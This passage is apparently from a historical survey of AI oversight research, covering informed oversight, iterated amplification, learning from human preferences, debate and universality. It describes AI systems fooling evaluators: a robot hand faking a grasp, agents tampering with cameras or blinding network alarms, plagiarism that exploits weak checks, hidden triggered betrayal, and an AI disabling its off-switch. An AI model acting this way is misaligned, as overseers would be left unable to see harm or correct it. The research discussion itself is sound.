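examples of that action. With a punishment of 2/*p*, the variance is about 4/*p*. An error of 0.5 is small enough for the agent to learn that copying is worse than doing nothing. It then needs about 16/*p* examples. For the library that is 160,000 copied essays, which is expensive but possible. For a test that succeeds once in a billion tries it is 16 billion, and for the toy model it is about 2⁸⁴.

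Saunders answered that a sufficiently intelligent agent could understand how the overseer computes its reward and would not need to experience the punishment. During training, it could ask her whether particular actions are forbidden and use her answers in its estimate of the reward. Developers could also show it made-up examples of plagiarism and their punishments. The commenter thought that an agent trained on such examples might learn only that those methods are punished, when the developers most need to prevent the methods they haven't imagined.

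Saunders also suggested that an overseer smarter than the agent could raise *p* by reading parts of the agent's memory. The commenter replied that this brings back the original problem, since the overseer would have to understand the agent's design. There is still a small gain, because a one in a thousand chance of detecting plagiarism is easier to achieve than a 90% chance. I think the proposal adds about that much, since it lets a weak test replace a strong one only if the test isn't too weak.

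Another proposal tried to make cheating unattractive without detecting it. Its starting point, in *Informed oversight through an entropy maximization objective*, is that the agent can choose freely among all the outputs that the overseer rates equally highly, and some of them may be bad. The proposal rewards the agent for varying its outputs as well as for their ratings. Let *q* be some reference distribution over outputs, for instance one that makes every string equally likely, and let *k* be a positive constant. The agent does best by producing each output *y* with a probability proportional to

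*q*(*y*) × exp(*B*(*y*)/*k*)

The agent then has to spread its choices over all the highly rated outputs. If honest answers greatly outnumber dishonest ones, most of its answers will be honest.

Christiano replied that this fails in his toy model. To reward variety, developers must estimate how varied the agent's outputs are. If an agent uses the shortcut with a random *z* each time, its strings look as varied as honest ones, and neither the overseer nor a system that estimates variety can tell them apart. He added that dishonest answers may be more numerous than honest ones, because a good plan can be tightly constrained, while a plan with a subtle mistake in one step leaves the agent free to vary all the other steps.

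No experiments accompanied these arguments, but Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* described one that researchers could run. An agent rewrites a set of records so that they stay close to the originals but no longer reveal a sensitive fact, such as each person's sex. The overseer sees the rewritten records, with the sensitive fact attached to half of them, and tries to guess it for the other half. The agent gets more reward when she fails. The developers also reward it for hiding the fact in the records in a form that its own network can read. The agent gives the overseer a copy of that network as an explanation, which she can run to see how badly it is deceiving her, but it can choose how much to scramble the copy. Saunders expected the agent to find a code that it could read and the overseer couldn't, but reported no results.

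### Good as far as the agent can tell

In a separate post on reward engineering (turning what people want into a reward an agent can learn from), Christiano asked how accurate the overseer's judgment has to be. The overseer can carry out an action and watch its immediate consequences before rating it, but some inaccuracy is inevitable because she has to forecast effects that may take forty years to appear.

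She may also do better by comparing two actions than by scoring each one separately. If she judges whether a cup of coffee is good for Alice by estimating how happy Alice will be in a year with and without it and subtracting, the errors in the two estimates will be much larger than the effect of one drink. She will judge more accurately by thinking only about the difference. Christiano proposed having two agents suggest actions and rewarding each for how its suggestion compares with the other's. Neither should then settle on an action that is clearly worse than another it could have thought of. This deals with noise in her judgment, but if both agents know that one essay is a copy and she doesn't, she will still choose the copy.

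No reward will match a person's preferences perfectly, but Christiano argued that it is enough for the reward to capture them "for all that the agent can tell". If two actions have the same expected reward, the agent should be unable to predict which one the person would really prefer.

Suppose the agent has written two essays and the overseer would rate both 0.8. She would like one of them better if she reread it in ten years, but the agent has no idea which, so it can't exploit the flaw in her rating. If the agent knows that one of the essays is a copy, it can exploit the flaw, and the condition from the two Bayesian reasoners fails. That condition is easier to meet than perfect accuracy because it depends on what the agent knows, but for the same reason it becomes harder to meet as the agent improves.

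*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a case where the overseer lacks the knowledge to judge an action. A chief executive with no technical training supervises an AI coding agent, which proposes to rewrite part of the company's login system. The agent inspects the code, which she can't do, and finds a hidden fault that the change will expose, so that logins will sometimes fail when many people use the system at once. To her, the change looks like any other improvement. The agent, in turn, doesn't know whether she cares more about reliability or speed. Her position is worse than that of Christiano's overseer, who was supposed to be smarter than the agent, because she understands code less well than the agent does.

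The test excuses an agent that causes harm by accident. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets the same aim of having the overseer know everything the system knows, including reasons the system couldn't itself explain. They note that this doesn't address side effects that the system didn't know about either. They consider informed oversight tractable in principle but don't know whether it will work in practice.

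Christiano had listed this problem among the harder ones at the end of his post on rewards, and thought there might be inherent limits to delegation. He later said it no longer seemed to him the most serious problem, but a closely related one was central to his work in 2021. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Developers use the model to search for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. The model may have predicted that somebody will interfere with the cameras, while the people judging the plan see only the footage.

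## 2016–2018: what amplification asked of the overseer

An overseer who must know everything the agent knows needs a lot of capable help that she can trust. In 2016, Christiano published a plan for supplying that help, a training scheme called ALBA that turned bootstrapping into a fixed cycle. Later versions are called iterated amplification and iterated distillation and amplification.

The cycle starts with a person, Hugh, and a simple agent *A*₁ that he can train and judge unaided. In the amplification step, Hugh takes on a task that is too hard for one copy of *A*₁. He gives parts of it to many copies and puts their answers together. The group is slow and expensive, but it should be more capable than any of its members. In the distillation step, developers train a new agent, *A*₂, with the group as its overseer. *A*₂ works alone and answers quickly, and ideally it is nearly as good as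 the group. Hugh then calls on copies of *A*₂, and the cycle repeats:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = the agent that Hugh and many copies of *A*ₙ train together

Christiano needed only a procedure that turns an agent into a somewhat better one and a way to keep the improvement through training, not a definition of a perfect agent. If a group of copies does 10% better than a single copy, but the new agent trained to match the group falls 10% short of it, the new agent performs at 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times the level of the old one, which is slightly worse.

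The scheme also assumes that the group is smarter than the agent it is training, which is plausible because the agent is learning to approach the group's level. Hubinger (2020) pointed out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that an agent might still overtake the group by finding a much more compact way to do the same work, and that the method would take too much computation unless agents compress the work. He added that even a smarter group might fail to catch an agent that is hiding something, because hiding may be easier than finding.

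ALBA also required the agent to learn from very few ratings, because the group's judgments took a lot of work to produce. The group had to solve the informed oversight problem, or the agent could still exploit facts the group didn't know. The agent also had to avoid disastrous actions in situations that no rating covered.

### Judging one step at a time

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates the amplification step with the job of protecting a computer network. One person can't manage every detail of a large network's security or judge whether an AI system is managing it well. The method assumes only that a person can split a task into smaller parts and do the smallest ones. For example, a person can split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into questions about how someone might attack the servers, how someone might attack the routers, and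 how those attacks might interact. A person can also decide whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

This suits approval because Hugh never has to rate the whole strategy. In 2014 he had to foresee which action would have better consequences, which for a network could mean predicting a year of attacks. With amplification, he decides whether a question is worth asking and what follows from the answers, much as he would have approved single steps of a chess search.

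Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, gave a longer example, choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Developers could train an AI system on how such designs turned out, but each new result would take about ten years. Hugh can instead ask copies of the agent to compare the designs' usefulness, cost and risks. The cost question splits further into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and a copy working on construction can look for comparable projects.

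Someone then has to decide how to weigh money spent now against money spent later, and how much risk is acceptable. The agent is supposed to learn these value judgments from how Hugh combines the copies' answers. Nothing outside the group defines a good answer, so if neither Hugh nor the copies think to ask whether a tunnel might flood, training will never show the agent that they should have. Hugh can reduce this danger by having copies search for risks he hasn't thought of, but he still has to recognise a real risk when they report one.

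The group of copies doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, the next agent can still learn from them, and the copies can work one after another on tasks that can't be done in parallel.

Distillation also discards the group's steps. Developers train the new agent to match the group's answers, and it may reach them in a completely different way. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei count this as an advantage, because solving a problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it means that Hugh has approved of steps the new agent may never take, so he has to find out separately how the agent reaches its answers.

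### Copying the overseer or earning its approval

Developers can use the group to train the new agent in two ways, which Hubinger calls imitative and approval-based amplification. As in Christiano's two approximations of HCH, the agent learns either to predict the overseer's answer or to earn a high rating for its own. Imitation requires Hugh and the copies to know how to produce a good answer, at least piece by piece, but only approval requires them to assess an unfamiliar one.

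Judging something is usually easier than producing it, so Hubinger expected that approval might train agents more efficiently and might lead to ideas that no person would have had. But an agent trained this way can also offer bad ideas that sound convincing. People will notice faults that show quickly, but if the faults take years to appear, approval-based training will look better than it is. Training for approval also directly rewards the agent for fooling Hugh, so it may encourage the agent to hide facts from him or make its inner workings harder to read.

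The two methods also differ in what they would produce with unlimited training. Perfect imitation leads to HCH, the tree of people who consult copies of themselves. Its members are all human, so one can at least reason about what they would do. In the approval-based tree, people alternate with models. Each model seeks the approval of a person, who consults an earlier model, which sought the approval of another person, and so on. To trust the result, one would have to know how every model behaves. Hubinger noted that Hugh could make the two methods converge by rating each answer on how close it is to the one he would have given before seeing it. Hubinger doubted this would work in practice, because seeing the model's answer could change what Hugh thinks he would have said.

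Christiano nevertheless came to prefer training for approval. According to Wei Dai, who discussed it with him by email in 2019, he thought imitation causes problems once the group can do things the trained model can't. A beginner who copies a grandmaster's queen sacrifice but can't play the moves that follow will lose the queen and then the game. If the grandmaster rates the beginner's moves instead, the beginner can learn sensible moves that he can follow up.

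Approval therefore requires more of the overseer, who must assess answers she could not have written. Christiano replied that the overseer is the whole group, and he accepted that a person without AI assistants wouldn't understand what the agent was doing. Imitation also requires understanding. In Hubinger's version, the group inspects the agent for signs of deception, because an agent that copies the group's answers may still have aims of its own.

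### Learning a backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested whether an agent could learn from very few human judgments. They trained agents to control simulated robots and to play Atari games without letting them see the score. The overseers were ordinary people without AI assistants, so the experiment did not involve amplification.

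The human overseer watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. She could also call them equally good or say that she couldn't compare them. A neural network called a reward predictor learned to account for her choices. It gave every moment of behaviour a number, and if *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the totals for the two clips, its prediction was

P(she prefers clip 1) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

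If two clips have the same total predicted reward, the model gives a 50% chance that a person will prefer clip 1. The chance rises to 73% if clip 1's total is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. The model also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, since someone who isn't paying attention can get even an obvious comparison wrong. The agent trained to maximise the predicted reward while people continued to compare new clips.

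On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons and gave more uneven results. The agents matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but with human feedback they never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of a person's time.

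The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no score existed. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, while the robot practiced for about 70 simulated hours. A reward formula that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

The people who compared the clips only had to recognise a one-legged backflip, not know how to do one or which motors produce it. This works as long as the clip shows everything that matters, and in one case it didn't. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

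The robot could have deceived the evaluator without any idea that it was doing so. A real grasp and a fake one looked the same on the screen, so they earned the same rating, and the fake one was presumably easier to learn. A cleverer evaluator watching the same clip would have had the same trouble, because she would still have lacked a second view of the scene. The white lines supplied the missing information, but they were added only after somebody noticed the trick. OpenAI concluded that the method is only as good as the evaluator's sense of what correct behaviour looks like.

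The timing of people's ratings also mattered. In one variant, the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The predictor learned only part of what people wanted, and agents that maximised its output behaved strangely. In Pong, one agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to win any, and kept up extremely long rallies. Judgments of a weak agent's behaviour don't cover what a stronger one will do, which is why ALBA renews its overseer in every cycle.

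### Five puzzles with scripted steps

The following year Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification itself. They chose five puzzles that a computer program can solve exactly, and wrote a short script to stand in for Hugh. The script could split a question into smaller ones and combine the answers, but did not solve the whole puzzle directly.

For example, a shuffle of 64 cards might always move the card in a given place to the same new place, and the question is where a card will be after up to 63 such shuffles. To find its place after twelve, the script asked the agent where it would be after six, then asked where a card starting from that place would be after six more. For an odd number of shuffles, it also looked up the result of one more shuffle. The script could always look up the result of a single shuffle correctly, so it could work out two or three shuffles without the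 agent's help. Once the agent had learned those answers, the script could use them to work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on up to 63.

| Puzzle | How the script split a question | Times the script was consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Find a variable defined by a chain of assignments | Look up its definition and ask for the two values it uses | 6,000 |
| Find a card after repeated shuffles | Ask about half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
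| Add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | Fill the first gap in the pattern with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the group a point belongs to | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest route between two points in a network | Ask for the first stop on the route, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

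These counts are low because the researchers also trained a second network to predict the script's decisions, and it replaced the script most of the time. The agent learned by supervised learning from the answers that this second network produced with the agent's help. For comparison, the researchers trained another agent directly on correct answers, which took tens of millions of examples. The amplified agent did about as well without ever seeing a correct answer to a whole puzzle, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice the computation per question.

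The result is evidence that training can stay stable when the agent's only target is a group of copies of itself. Errors could have spread, since a wrong answer to a small question can make the answer to a larger one wrong. Accuracy on harder questions lagged behind accuracy on easier ones, but it kept rising.

The experiment showed much less about overseers. OpenAI wrote that the tasks had direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know", and that it had left real people out for now because they would add complications. Every split was correct by design, since six shuffles followed by six more, for example, are always twelve shuffles. Nobody had to decide whether a step was good or see why it was, and the basic facts were never in doubt. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei said the results did not show whether people can break interesting real tasks into pieces, or whether a network could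 learn to do so when the pieces are messy.

They had also used the imitative method, in which the agent learned to predict the group's answers. Nobody rated the answers, so the agent was not trained to win human approval. For many important uses, they expected to train a reward function from the group's judgments and have the agent maximise it. An agent trained that way could exploit the group's mistakes, as the robot hand had exploited the camera.

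### How little each person may see

Real people would have to do what the script did. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders (2018) argued that readers had been imagining the wrong kind of overseer. Many of Christiano's posts suggest what Saunders called a high-bandwidth overseer, who has between fifteen minutes and a day and can read as much of the material as time allows. In a more recent post, however, Christiano had described a low-bandwidth overseer, who can only be shown messages from a limited set of short ones.

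Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Two arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10⁸ combinations. Ordinary English prose is more predictable, so these set sizes correspond to messages of about 10 and 38 words. Helpers pass on pointers to longer material without reading it.

The limit is for security. Some input, such as a clever argument or a threat, might corrupt whoever reads it, and a corrupted helper could pass it on to the others. If the set of messages is small enough, developers have some hope of checking that none of them does this. But the limit also keeps people from using most of what they know but can't explain. A translator who reads a whole sentence uses a feel for the language that she can't write down as rules, and a group of helpers who each see only a few words can't use it. Christiano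 accepted that such a group might translate worse than one person, and suggested that the group could instead work out how to use a human translator safely.

Christiano was more hopeful about recognising pictures. He had played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image shows. One debater says that it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, supports this by saying that two lines meet at an angle of 60 degrees, and continues down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano thought that the honest debater could win quite easily. He also thought that a group could follow the same chain of claims upwards and identify the cat, even if each person understood only one small claim and nobody saw the cat itself.

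Saunders also showed how sensible steps can add up to a bad plan. A helper who has to answer "What action does the user want me to take?" might split it into "What are the user's values?" and "What action is best according to these values?" Each question looks reasonable, but together they make the group choose whatever action scores best on its guess at the user's values, which is the goal-directed behaviour that approval-direction was meant to replace. A helper has to know enough about AI safety to foresee this before approving the split. Under high-bandwidth oversight she might also notice later that the answer looks wrong, but she probably won't if she sees only ten words.

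### Yudkowsky's objection

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of amplification, and the published version includes Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system made of well-meaning parts need not be well-meaning. He used the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols, so that his replies make sense to Chinese speakers outside. Searle used the example to argue that a computer running such rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky argued that if the room as a whole can understand something the man doesn't, then the man's preferences have no influence over the room, so he couldn't, for example, choose the dish if the room ordered dinner.

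Christiano once described to Yudkowsky how a large amplified group might work. Each person would work for a single day, and they would pass around one another's phone numbers, but none of them would have any idea of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He thought that an agent's good intentions apply only to what it understands, so if no one in the bureaucracy can see which actions have which consequences, and why, it may do terrible things even though everyone in it is decent.

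Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which describe how fast a slope is changing. He imagined helpers who each start out knowing arithmetic and can learn some algebra in the day available, and asked how they could invent the technique together unless they were carrying out the steps of a more intelligent program that none of them understood. They would then be like a dog trained to operate a computer. They might be free to refuse a step, but they couldn't tell whether the program was using the technique for good or ill.

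Yudkowsky also questioned the comparison with AlphaGo, the Go program whose training resembles amplification. AlphaGo searches through many possible moves, trains a network to predict the search's choice, and then uses the improved network in a new search. It keeps improving because the rules of Go determine who won. He imagined a Go network that plays a little better the longer it runs, and a second network trained to reproduce the conclusions the first reaches after running for a while. Repeating this will not improve the networks forever. If the original would eventually stop improving however long it ran, its successors will stop too, and there is no outside score to show that they have stopped.

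Christiano agreed with this last point. He replied that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he expected people who thought for long enough to reach good enough answers. On the main objection, he said he was arguing that harmful behaviour comes from some part of the system searching hard for an outcome that nobody wants, not that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". He therefore wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing one, and repeat.

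Christiano accepted that well-meaning agents could carry out a harmful search together, and that in that case "we're back to square one". He and Yudkowsky still disagreed about whether difficult thinking can be split up without this happening. Christiano hoped to settle the question by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment. He believed machine learning could already do things that looked harder to him than inventing Hessian-free optimization, but he wasn't sure Yudkowsky would agree.

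On Christiano's account, the people in the group don't all have to understand the finished reasoning, but each must recognise when a step would start a search for something nobody has approved. A trained helper could learn to refuse a step like "What action is best according to these values?" She would find it much harder to recognise if it reached her broken into small comparisons of numbers. The 2018 puzzles couldn't test this, because a script can't be misled about the purpose of its own steps.

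Yudkowsky raised a further problem about the training step, which he called getting X and only X. Developers who want a program that solves Rubik's Cubes can easily test that it does, but they can't easily test that it does nothing else. The program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile-phone signals. An exact copy of a decent person would avoid this problem, because the copy's programs would contain only what the person would have put there. This was what interested Yudkowsky most about amplification. But he thought exact copying requires more ability than doing the task well. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator and still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI system able to copy people that closely would therefore already be very powerful, and developers would have to control it before they could use it to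 build the safe one. A copy that merely seems human to human judges isn't good enough, since it could differ from a person in any way the judges can't detect.

Christiano thought perfect imitation was unrealistic and didn't rely on it. To get X and only X, he wanted a smarter overseer with insight into the agent's thinking, which is the informed oversight problem again. He suggested training a network to explain the agent and letting it share part of the agent's network, so that it could use what the agent had learned. Developers would also have to search for situations in which the agent might behave badly. He wrote that if either informed oversight or this kind of reliability proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

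Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed about more than the tone of Yudkowsky's critique suggests. Christiano called the difficulties Yudkowsky raised legitimate, and Yudkowsky wrote that he was still excited by Christiano's thinking, although he didn't believe the scheme worked. He expected anyone who tried it to either get a system too weak to be useful or need a dangerous superintelligence to build it. In 2026, Byrnes still pointed to Yudkowsky's arguments when explaining why he rejects amplification, and added his own objection that imitating people can't teach a system to keep learning as they do.

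## 2018–2022: should an overseer refuse actions it does not understand?

In the 2018 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano asked Robert Wiblin to imagine an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with physics nobody can understand. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or reject it because they don't understand it. If they always reject such designs, he said, they will be "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

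He didn't want people to rely on approving actions and seeing what happened, either. A company can train an AI to make business decisions by rewarding it for profit, without caring how it makes them, and he thought this raised serious safety concerns. He wanted overseers to reward a decision "because we understand why it's good". This was stricter than the 2014 rule, which only required Hugh to expect good consequences.

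Refusal is a disadvantage mainly because of competition, which Christiano called in some sense the only reason there is a problem. If people could opt out and keep what they own, a careful group could develop AI slowly and try to understand everything. But a group that rejects designs it doesn't understand will fall behind one that builds them. Christiano guessed that without competition the problem might be a third as large, since people would still hurry to have nicer things.

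Some researchers thought an overseer could refuse actions it did not understand and lose very little. They wanted to use AI for a single "pivotal act" that would greatly improve humanity's position on AI safety, and such an act may not require any action beyond human understanding. Christiano wanted a method that would keep working however capable the systems became. He also expected the dilemma to appear early, because an AI can be far ahead of people in one field while still behind them in most others.

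### Letting a second AI attack the proposal

Christiano's suggested solution was debate, which he had proposed with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei. One AI recommends the accelerator design, a second explains what is wrong with it, and they take turns responding while a person judges. If the critic can attack each claim in ten ways and the debate lasts six rounds, there are a million possible lines of attack, and the judge follows only the one the critic chooses. If the critic loses even though it could have chosen any of them, the judge has some reason to think the others would have failed too.

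It is an open question whether debate works when the subject is far beyond the judge. Christiano asked Wiblin to imagine someone who knows no calculus judging two quantum physicists who disagree about an experiment. She won't learn the theory during the debate, but her verdict has to depend on it. Christiano didn't think societies had a good record of settling disputes across such large gaps in expertise.

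He worried less about judges who make random mistakes. If a judge is right 60% of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of 101 judgments will be right about 98% of the time. But repeating the debate doesn't help if she always falls for the same kind of argument. He worried most about whether the honest side has any advantage when the truth is much more complicated than anything the judge can understand.

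### "Why not give it a low rating?"

In a 2019 exchange, Wei Dai asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't just refuse actions it didn't understand. Dai had never quite seen why informed oversight mattered, although Arbital had called it a serious obstacle to approval-directed agents. The usual example was an agent that plagiarises instead of creating original work, and the stakes seemed low. Christiano pointed to his new post about an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The overseer there may see every bit the agent sends without knowing what those bits will do.

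Dai proposed that the overseer give a low rating to any action whose rationale she can't understand. The agent would then do no better than its overseer, but amplification would make the overseer more capable later. Dai was relying on the 2014 post, where Christiano wrote that an optimal agent may make decisions whose consequences the overseer, Hugh, would approve of but can't anticipate. Dai took this to mean that Hugh rewards an action only if he can foresee its good consequences.

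That is a fair reading of the 2014 rule, but a person can foresee a consequence without understanding it. Someone who has taken aspirin before can foresee that it will relieve a headache without knowing how. Much of the exchange was about whether an overseer may approve an action when they can foresee its consequences but don't understand them.

Christiano first answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that using such actions may be important to how people behave intelligently. An overseer who insists on reasons cannot use such an action until she finds the reason it works. Amplification may eventually let her find it, but by then the agent will have better ideas with even more obscure reasons. For example, if she always needs three more rounds of amplification to explain what the agent has just discovered, she will always be three rounds behind a developer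 who doesn't ask for explanations.

Dai had also suggested that the agent explain each action. Christiano saw two problems with this. The overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, which makes the proposal more like debate, with its unanswered questions. An agent may also know things from complicated regularities in its training data that no hint will convey. For example, a defender trained on ten million records of network traffic might respond to a pattern that it can't explain in a message of reasonable length.

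Dai then explained that by "understand" he had meant only that the overseer can see that the action is good, even if she can't say why. The agent could explain that the action has worked every time, and she could check this. Christiano replied that if she accepts "well it worked, didn't it?" as an argument, the agent may again know something she doesn't, such as why an action that looked good was not actually good.

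### Three ways to defend a network

To compare the two policies, suppose that 100 attacks hit a company's network each month and that the agent can propose three changes. The overseer learns about break-ins from an alarm system.

| Change | Attacks that succeed | Attacks the alarms report | Can she see why it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a standard patch | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Alter the timing of certain messages | 10 | 10 | No |
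| Alter a setting that also blinds the alarms | 80 | 0 | No |

If the overseer refuses whatever she doesn't understand, she turns down the best change along with the worst and installs the patch, and 40 attacks succeed. If she tries each change for a month and goes by results, she chooses the setting that blinds the alarms, because its record shows no attacks, and 80 attacks succeed without her ever hearing of them.

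Christiano himself described the second failure. If a person rewards an AI when it looks as if nobody has attacked her, the AI searches for actions that will lead her to conclude that nobody has. One way is to undermine whatever would have told her about an attack. Similarly, if she rewarded it for making her rich, it might only convince her that she was rich.

To choose the timing change, she needs to know that the third change blinds the alarms, but not why the timing change works.

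### Consequences that nobody can list

The policy of refusal is also hard to state. Christiano pointed out that actions don't divide into those whose consequences people fully understand and those whose consequences they don't. Even the standard patch will have effects the overseer hasn't thought of. She can't rate the patch lower for a bad effect she doesn't know about, and if she refuses every action with unknown effects, she will refuse everything.

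Dai suggested that the overseer ask how much she would approve of the action if she had come up with it herself. She would sometimes approve of something with bad effects she hadn't foreseen, but that would also happen if she made all the decisions. Christiano thought the cases were different because a person who makes a sophisticated decision generally understands why it works, unless she found it by luck or by a very powerful search. He considered powerful searches frightening for the same reason as the agent, and training an agent is itself such a search.

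Another participant imagined an agent that searches all possible plans for one that achieves something harmful but has an ordinary explanation and looks good to the overseer. A rule against confusing actions wouldn't stop this agent. In the network example, it could say that the third change reduces the load on the server that stores the alarm records, which might be true. Dai replied that further training should favour agents that care more about looking good and less about the harmful aim, until that aim disappeared. The participant agreed in theory, but said that in practice reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best possible agent.

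Dai also argued that people who decide for themselves face the problem with the alarms. Someone with an imperfect detector may try several defences and use one of them more because it happens to fool the detector. Christiano had conceded something close to this, writing that "stuff like X has had good consequences in the past" is too important a kind of reasoning to leave out, and that an overseer who uses it runs the same risk even if she rates every action in advance. The 2014 agent is therefore safe from this failure only if Hugh gives up a large part of ordinary good judgment.

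### What a costly overseer does to the price

Dai asked why an overseer who costs much more than other people's reward functions wouldn't make the whole method uncompetitive. Christiano answered that it depends on how often she has to rate anything. Suppose that producing an action costs 1, rating it costs 10, and she rates a fraction *f* of the actions. Then

average cost per action = 1 + 10*f*

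If she rates every action, each one takes 11 units of work. If she rates one in ten, the average is 2, and if she rates one in a hundred, it is 1.1. This is why ALBA required agents that learn from very few ratings. He added that even a tenfold slowdown might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

Dai wondered whether reinforcement learning was needed, since the agent could imitate the amplified overseer if she could already demonstrate the behaviour she wanted. Christiano didn't see how a system trained only by imitation could be competitive, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing.

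Dai also described a drawback that the formula leaves out. An agent trained by an elaborate overseer must use much of its capacity to predict her ratings, so it can test fewer possible actions than an agent trained on a simple score that is easy to predict. It may therefore do worse even if she rates very few actions.

Christiano thought the confusion came from mixing up several proposals, and Dai agreed. An overseer who refuses what she can't foresee isn't competitive, and the obvious remedy, rewarding whatever seems to work, isn't safe. Informed oversight is supposed to avoid both problems. Dai had missed this because the new post opened with the safety problem and, as far as Dai could tell, never used the word "competitive".

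### Knowing every fact without understanding every mechanism

In the exchange, Christiano described informed oversight as the overseer being able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. This is much more than Hugh needed in 2014, but it doesn't require the overseer to fully understand how the agent works.

He illustrated the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. A computer can use it to find a good formula for house prices from thousands of sales, which would be far harder by hand. But he thought the resulting formula probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

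In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define precisely what it means for one system to know everything another knows. Here A is a system that answers questions, such as a person with many AI assistants, and C is any computation, such as a neural network together with the process that trained it. We can learn what A believes by asking it, but C may be unable to answer in English or may conceal information, so Christiano allowed any reasonable way of attributing beliefs to C.

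For example, one can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it values a pawn at three tempi, or turns. If a program outputs 1 for a prime number but would have output 0 had the number not been prime, one can say that it knows the number is prime. The method is reasonable only if it doesn't solve the hard part of the problem itself. A program that says "yes" to every question doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though it answers correctly when asked.

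The comparison also needs an observer, because even a much better-informed system will be wrong about some things that a worse one gets right by chance. Let *E*ᴬ[*X*] be A's estimate of some quantity *X*, and let *E* be the observer's own estimates. Suppose she learns some facts Φ about what A and C believe. A dominates C if, for every *X* and every suitable Φ,

*E*[*X* | Φ] = *E*[*E*ᴬ[*X*] | Φ]

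Her best guess is always whatever she expects A to say. Suppose A estimates a 30% chance of a hidden break-in, while the network's behaviour implies an estimate of 90%. If she hears both figures and still says 30%, she trusts A completely. If she moves towards 90% because the network may have detected something that A missed, A doesn't dominate the network.

No fixed system can dominate every computation, since there is always a more complicated one. Christiano therefore let the system, A, use more resources as the computation, C, grows, ideally only a constant factor more than C. He called A ascription universal if, for every C, it dominates all the beliefs that anyone could reasonably attribute to C, given those resources.

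An overseer like this gives an agent the right incentives, by the following argument:

1. She rates each action by her own estimate of its value, *E*ᴬ[*U*(*a*)].
2. The agent chooses the action with the highest rating, so she believes that it is the best of those the agent considered.
3. She is universal, so an observer who knew what both she and the agent believed would trust her estimates.
4. The observer therefore also expects the chosen action to be best, even knowing everything the agent knows.

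Christiano's 2016 derivation required perfect reasoners and an overseer who had observed everything the agent had. Universality also covers what the agent has inferred from its observations, so the overseer would know about the flood that made the river house nearly worthless and rate the house accordingly. Researchers later proved a related result about an AI that a person can switch off. If she is rational and knows everything the AI knows, it can always leave the decision to her. If each of them sees only part of the situation, the AI may have reason to disable the switch even though she is rational.

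The argument assumes that the agent chooses whatever the overseer would rate highest, so it doesn't cover situations unlike the ones in training. An agent might have learned to behave well until it sees that somebody has factored a certain enormous number. Before then, it need not know that it will ever behave badly, so an overseer who knows everything it knows won't find out. Hubinger pointed out that a system could also look for ways to betray its users and then store only the results, as a table of responses. Nobody would attribute a plan to a table, so the overseer has to be universal for the whole training process as well as for the finished agent.

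### Trusting methods that merely work

Most of Christiano's doubts concerned programs that succeed for no clear reason. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he imagined a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. It finds the table of numbers with the largest determinant (a single number computed from the whole table) among those that meet certain constraints, then reads its forecast from one corner. The rest of the table may contain beliefs about many other things, but the rows have no labels to show what they represent.

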